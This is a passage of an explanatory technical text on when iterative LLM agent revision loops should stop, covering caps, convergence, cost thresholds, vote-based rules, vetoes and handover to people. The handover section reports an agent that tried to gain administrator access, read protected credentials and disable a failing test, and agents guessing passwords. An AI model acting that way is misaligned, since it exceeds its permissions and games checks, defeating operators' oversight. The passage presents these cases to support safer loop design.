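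## Rules for when an agent should stop revising

An acceptance gate checks one revision at a time and does not end the loop. Every further round adds another chance of a wrong decision at the gate, so a developer also needs a stopping rule. The rule must specify when revising ends and what happens to the work.

### Keep, return or hand over

An agent that stops revising can keep the current version, return to an earlier one, or hand the task to a person. Keeping the current version makes sense when another round would probably not improve it. Returning to an earlier version requires saved copies and a way to compare them. Handing the task over makes sense when the agent lacks the authority or access to fix what is wrong.

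Many loops keep whatever the model wrote last. In the login example, a rule that ended the loop after round seven would have kept a function without its username check, so the safe choice was to go back to round five.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) measured how much answer quality depends on which draft is kept. One copy of a small Llama model answered questions from supplied documents and another criticised the answers, for up to six rounds. On 60 test questions, the last draft had an average quality score of 0.670 out of 1. None of the practical stopping rules changed this by more than 0.03, but picking each question's best-scoring draft raised it by 0.115. Some of that gain is inflated by chance, because the same noisy scores were used to pick the drafts and to grade them.

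### Fixed caps

A fixed cap ends the loop after a set number of rounds. *OpenSkill* (2026), which describes agents that build their own skills, allows three retries after failed checks. A cap requires no information about the work and limits how far small losses can add up. Three is a sensible number for security requests, since most of the rounds that improved security in Shukla and Joshi's experiment were among the first three.

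But the same cap can help in one case and do great harm in another. Wu and colleagues, who applied the two-state model to agents' plans, had a small Qwen model repair its answers to school mathematics problems five times. In a favourable setting, the share of correct answers rose from 74.0 to 87.5 percent. In a stress setting, the researchers altered numbers or conditions in the copy of each problem that the model used for repairs, and the share fell from 70.0 to 11.6 percent. A cap of zero would also prevent some useful corrections, since coding agents completed more chains of requests when a single outside message told them that their work had failed.

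### Stopping when the text settles

A convergence rule ends the loop when the revisions become very small. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times each. They measured the size of each revision as the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced (the edit distance) divided by the length of the longer version.

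With the model's randomness turned down to zero, the average distance fell from 0.0592 in the first revision to 0.0003 in the tenth. With the default randomness, it closely followed this curve, where *t* is 0 for the first revision:

distance ≈ 0.0585 × exp(−0.923*t*) + 0.0070

The part of the distance between successive versions that exceeds 0.0070 shrinks by about 60 percent per round. After that, the model keeps changing about 0.7 percent of the text. The researchers call this textual relaxation and suggest stopping when two revisions in a row each have a distance below 0.02 and change the word count by less than 3 percent. All 50 abstracts met this condition under both settings. A Gemini model compared versions of ten abstracts and preferred the last version every time.

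The prompt probably helped the text converge, since it told the model to leave optimal sentences alone and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. A loop that keeps receiving requests for new features would be less likely to converge. The measure captures only surface changes, and the experiment used only scientific abstracts.

A text can also stop changing while it is unsafe. Once the username check is gone, the model may change only comments and spacing, and the agent then stops under the rule and keeps the unsafe version. The deletion itself can count toward convergence, because removing a 30-character line from a 3,000-character file gives a distance of 0.01, which is below the limit.

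Shrivastava's convergence rule instead compares the meaning of drafts, using numerical representations of the text. It used 38 percent fewer tokens than six fixed rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. However, keeping the first draft used 86 percent fewer tokens and scored slightly higher, so these questions left little room for revision to help. A measure of meaning could still miss a small change to a rule, such as "ask before deleting" becoming "ask before deleting if unsure".

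### Letting the model decide

A model can also decide when to stop. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt and tools for rewriting it, testing it and declaring it finished, and ran each model nine times. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only one. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run go past the usual limit of 20 rounds, and it reached 101.

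Stopping depended more on the model than on the goal it received, so replacing the model could unintentionally change the stopping rule. The prompts kept values such as honesty throughout the runs, but Stroganov measured the prompts' text, not how the models behaved when following them.

A separate critic may be no better at ending a loop. In Shrivastava's experiment, the critic could stop the loop by approving a draft, but it never did so before the six-round limit.

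In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to use a model's confidence in each token of its reasoning to choose whether to stop, recheck the work or try another approach. On competition mathematics, the method used about 2.7 rounds on average, and when it stopped confidently, the answer was correct 92.6 percent of the time. The network learned from right and wrong answers to mathematics problems, so its decisions may not show whether a safeguard survived, since a model could be very confident that an important check is redundant.

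### Weighing another round against its cost

If each round of revision costs money and the gains shrink, a round will eventually cost more than its improvement is worth. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) turns this into a rule for when to stop. Suppose a program with a perfect score of 1 is worth 50 cents and each round costs 1 cent. Another round is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise the score by more than 0.02.

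Hammar and colleagues prove that the best policy has a single threshold, the same in every round. The agent stops as soon as the score reaches it. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- A higher current score never makes the next score lower.
- The expected improvement shrinks as the score rises.
- The loop always keeps the best version so far.
- Every round costs the same, and the value of the result is proportional to its score.

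The loop keeps its best version, so the score can't fall. The expected improvement from another round therefore can't grow, and once a round isn't worth running, no later round will be.

Hammar and colleagues estimated typical improvements from 50 programming problems and tested the threshold on 50 others, using three models and four ways of weighing quality against cost. In all 12 combinations, the threshold gave a better average balance of quality and cost than every fixed cap from one to six rounds. They chart the gains separately for each combination and give no overall percentage. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds.

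The score measured speed and memory use, but it was zero if the program failed its tests, so no gain in speed could make up for a failed test. A safeguard without a test has no such protection. Deleting the username check would make the login function slightly faster, so this loop would keep the unsafe version as the best so far.

### Estimating whether another repair would help

The stopping rule of Wu and colleagues, VRR-Stop, accounts for the chance that a repair does damage. It starts with a belief *q*, the probability that the current item is good. At first, this is the share of good items in a calibration sample. The verifier then judges the item *m* times and accepts it *s* times. If *f* is the false-accept rate and *r* the false-reject rate, Bayes' rule gives an updated belief:

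weight for good = *q*(1 − *r*)ˢ*r*ᵐ⁻ˢ

weight for bad = (1 − *q*)*f*ˢ(1 − *f*)ᵐ⁻ˢ

updated belief = weight for good / (weight for good + weight for bad)

The agent then puts the belief into the earlier formula for the gain from one more repair, (1 − belief) × *a* − belief × *b*, where *a* is the repair rate and *b* is the damage rate. It repairs the item only if the gain is positive. Suppose *q* = 0.6, *f* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, and the verifier votes five times.

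| Accepting votes | Weight for good | Weight for bad | Updated belief | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.0394 | 0.0005 | 0.99 | −0.09 | Stop |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0044 | 0.0020 | 0.68 | +0.06 | Repair again |

The agent repairs its work when its belief is below 0.8, the fixed point for these rates, and stops when its belief is above it. If three of five votes accept the first version, the belief is 0.68, so the agent makes a repair, which raises the belief to 0.74. If three of five votes also accept the repaired version, the belief rises to just over 0.80 and the agent stops, even though the same vote led to a repair in the previous round.

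VRR-Stop does not need exact error rates, as long as the estimated gain has the right sign. With a Mistral model, the estimated false-accept rate was too low by 0.66, but final accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of what the rule achieved with the true rates.

In the stress setting with altered problems, VRR-Stop used an average of 0.72 repair rounds and ended with 72.2 percent of answers correct, compared with 11.6 percent after five fixed rounds of repair. The 60.6-point gain is large mainly because repair was so harmful in that setting. Without any repair, 70.0 percent were correct, and the 2.2-point difference from VRR-Stop could be due to chance. In the favourable setting, VRR-Stop reached 84.5 percent, slightly less than the 87.5 percent from five fixed rounds.

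The method also assumes that the votes are independent. With the rates in the example, five accepting votes would raise the belief above 0.999, but if the verifier repeated one judgement five times, the belief should be only 0.87. A test suite normally returns the same verdict every time, so Wu and colleagues recommend estimating such a verifier's error rates from labelled examples. They also estimate *a* and *b* from up to 300 labelled pairs of items, before and after repair.

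VRR-Stop evaluates only the next repair, so it can miss the best version when the rates change during a loop. In one test, the model's first drafts were too short, and two rounds of repair raised the share of correct answers from 45 to 87 percent. The researchers then began altering the problems, and by round six the share had fallen to 12 percent. VRR-Stop ended with 69.3 percent, compared with 86.7 percent from always keeping the second revision.

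### When the verifier barely discriminates

VRR-Stop fails badly when the verifier can hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A Llama verifier accepted 39 percent of correct answers and 36 percent of incorrect ones, so *J* was only 0.03. The calibration method estimated its false-reject rate at 0.08, when the true rate was 0.61. Under the formula above, this underestimate makes a rejection look like strong evidence that an answer is wrong, so the agent keeps repairing. The share of correct answers fell from 80.3 percent without repair to 22.3 percent with it.

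For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose VRR-Guard, which needs no estimates of error rates. It saves the best version so far and replaces it only if a new version gets at least five more votes than the saved one, out of eight. A saved version with four or more votes can therefore never be replaced. With the Llama verifier, VRR-Guard kept 79.3 percent of answers correct.

This caution is a disadvantage when repair works well. In the favourable setting, VRR-Guard reached 81.0 percent, compared with 87.5 percent after five fixed rounds. Wu and colleagues tested the two methods separately and did not test switching between them during a loop.

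### Handing over to a person

More revision cannot help an agent that lacks permission to make the necessary change. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 102 software repairs after adding obstacles such as missing packages and read-only files. In one run, a Gemini 3.5 Flash agent had enough evidence by step five to conclude that only an administrator could unlock the source folder. It continued until it reached the 80-step limit, trying to gain administrator access, read protected credentials and disable the failing test.

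When an obstacle required outside help, agents had enough evidence to recognise this after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls, even though they could have submitted their work as unverified. Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached a limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. The share in which agents made unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords, after they had enough evidence that they needed help fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent.

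The smaller Qwen3-Coder model used the tool in only 19.7 percent of these runs. On a separate set of tasks, a monitor that reminded it of the evidence raised its handover rate from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. When a script then removed the obstacle, the share of completed repairs rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent.

A person also needs to know where the agent left off. The reports almost always described the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7 percent did not fully describe what the agent had already changed or tested.

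Repeated failure can also signal that an agent should stop. *RELAY* (2026) describes a system that repairs old software builds with fixed rules. It stops when two attempts in a row end in the same failure, or when the next action would exceed its permitted scope. It records why it stopped, so whoever continues can tell a missing resource from a problem that needs a new approach.

### A hard halt that comes too late

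Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine several stopping rules. Their loop ends when any of these conditions holds:

- The quality score has changed by less than 0.01 for three rounds in a row.
- The estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high.
- The text has moved too far from the first version, by a weighted average of changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the distribution of responses.
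- The constraint score, which is the share of constraints the response satisfies, is zero.
- The loop has reached its maximum length, up to 20 rounds.

Measuring drift from the first version is sensible because it detects small changes that add up, even when each version is close to the last. The constraint rule has priority over the others, and Sahoo and colleagues call it a hard stop for violations of several critical constraints. But by their definition, the score reaches zero only when a response violates every constraint. If a response violates one of five, the score is 0.8 and this rule does not stop the loop.

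In tests of the system with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, quality rose by 18.3 percent on code, 16.8 percent on mathematics and 3.8 percent on questions that test truthfulness. There were no constraint violations on the code and mathematics tasks, but there were 170 on the truthfulness questions, including 91 fabrications. The average constraint score for the truthfulness questions was still 0.987, so an average close to 1 can hide many violations.

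The experiment included no loop without the safeguards, so it can't show that they prevented anything. Sahoo and colleagues also report inconsistent results. They write in one place that 27.5 percent of tasks converged and in another that 91.5 percent did. They also count 3,780 rounds, or 20 per task, although most tasks supposedly met a stopping condition much earlier.

### Why an invariant needs its own veto

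A stopping rule based on average quality can allow a revision that risks removing a safety property if the expected gain elsewhere is larger. In the worked example with three accepting votes, another repair raises the chance of a good plan by 6 percentage points. Suppose each repair also has a 2 percent chance of removing the instruction "delete nothing without approval". VRR-Stop includes that risk in the overall damage rate and repairs the plan again because the expected improvements outweigh the risk.

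Applying the same formula to the instruction alone doesn't solve the problem, because it implies that the agent should never revise anything. When nothing restores a lost instruction, every revision has a negative expected gain.

A separate veto, such as a regression test that can reject a revision regardless of its score, protects the instruction while still allowing useful revisions. When the test fails, the loop returns to the last version that passed. The repair rate for detected losses is then close to 1, because restoring the instruction doesn't depend on a later revision. The check has to come before an action such as deleting a file.

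*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent hand over to a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is over budget. Any one condition is enough, so high confidence can't compensate for an irreversible action. *Think Before You Act* (2026) also recommends handing over when a rule prohibits an action outright, since no revision of the plan could make that action acceptable.

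An agent should not get unlimited retries after a veto, because each unsafe attempt is another chance for the veto's test to miss a violation. After a few rejections, the agent should keep the last safe version and ask a person.

### What a veto costs

Strict vetoes sometimes block useful work. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS left almost a quarter of the requested changes undone, and the ablation audit sharply lowered task success in OpsSim.

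Safeguards reduce task success much less when they do not conflict with the task, as with the frozen safety text in AppWorld. In Chen and colleagues' software repairs, the option to hand over changed the number of tasks solved without obstacles by at most four out of 102 for any model, raising it for some and lowering it for others. The option also caused ten handovers, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, over temporary faults that would have cleared after a retry.

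Handing over also takes people's time. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, people took over some chats that were beyond the AI agent's abilities. Those chats took 19.1 percent longer than comparable ones that people had handled from the start, with no detectable difference in quality. Waiting too long to hand over also has a drawback, because human help was much less effective once customers had become upset.

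False alarms accumulate as developers add vetoes. If each veto wrongly rejects 2 percent of good revisions and the errors are independent, five vetoes block about 10 percent of good revisions, while fifty block 64 percent. Developers should therefore reserve vetoes for a few invariants whose loss would be serious and whose tests are reliable. When one of those invariants often conflicts with the task, a person should decide whether to change it.
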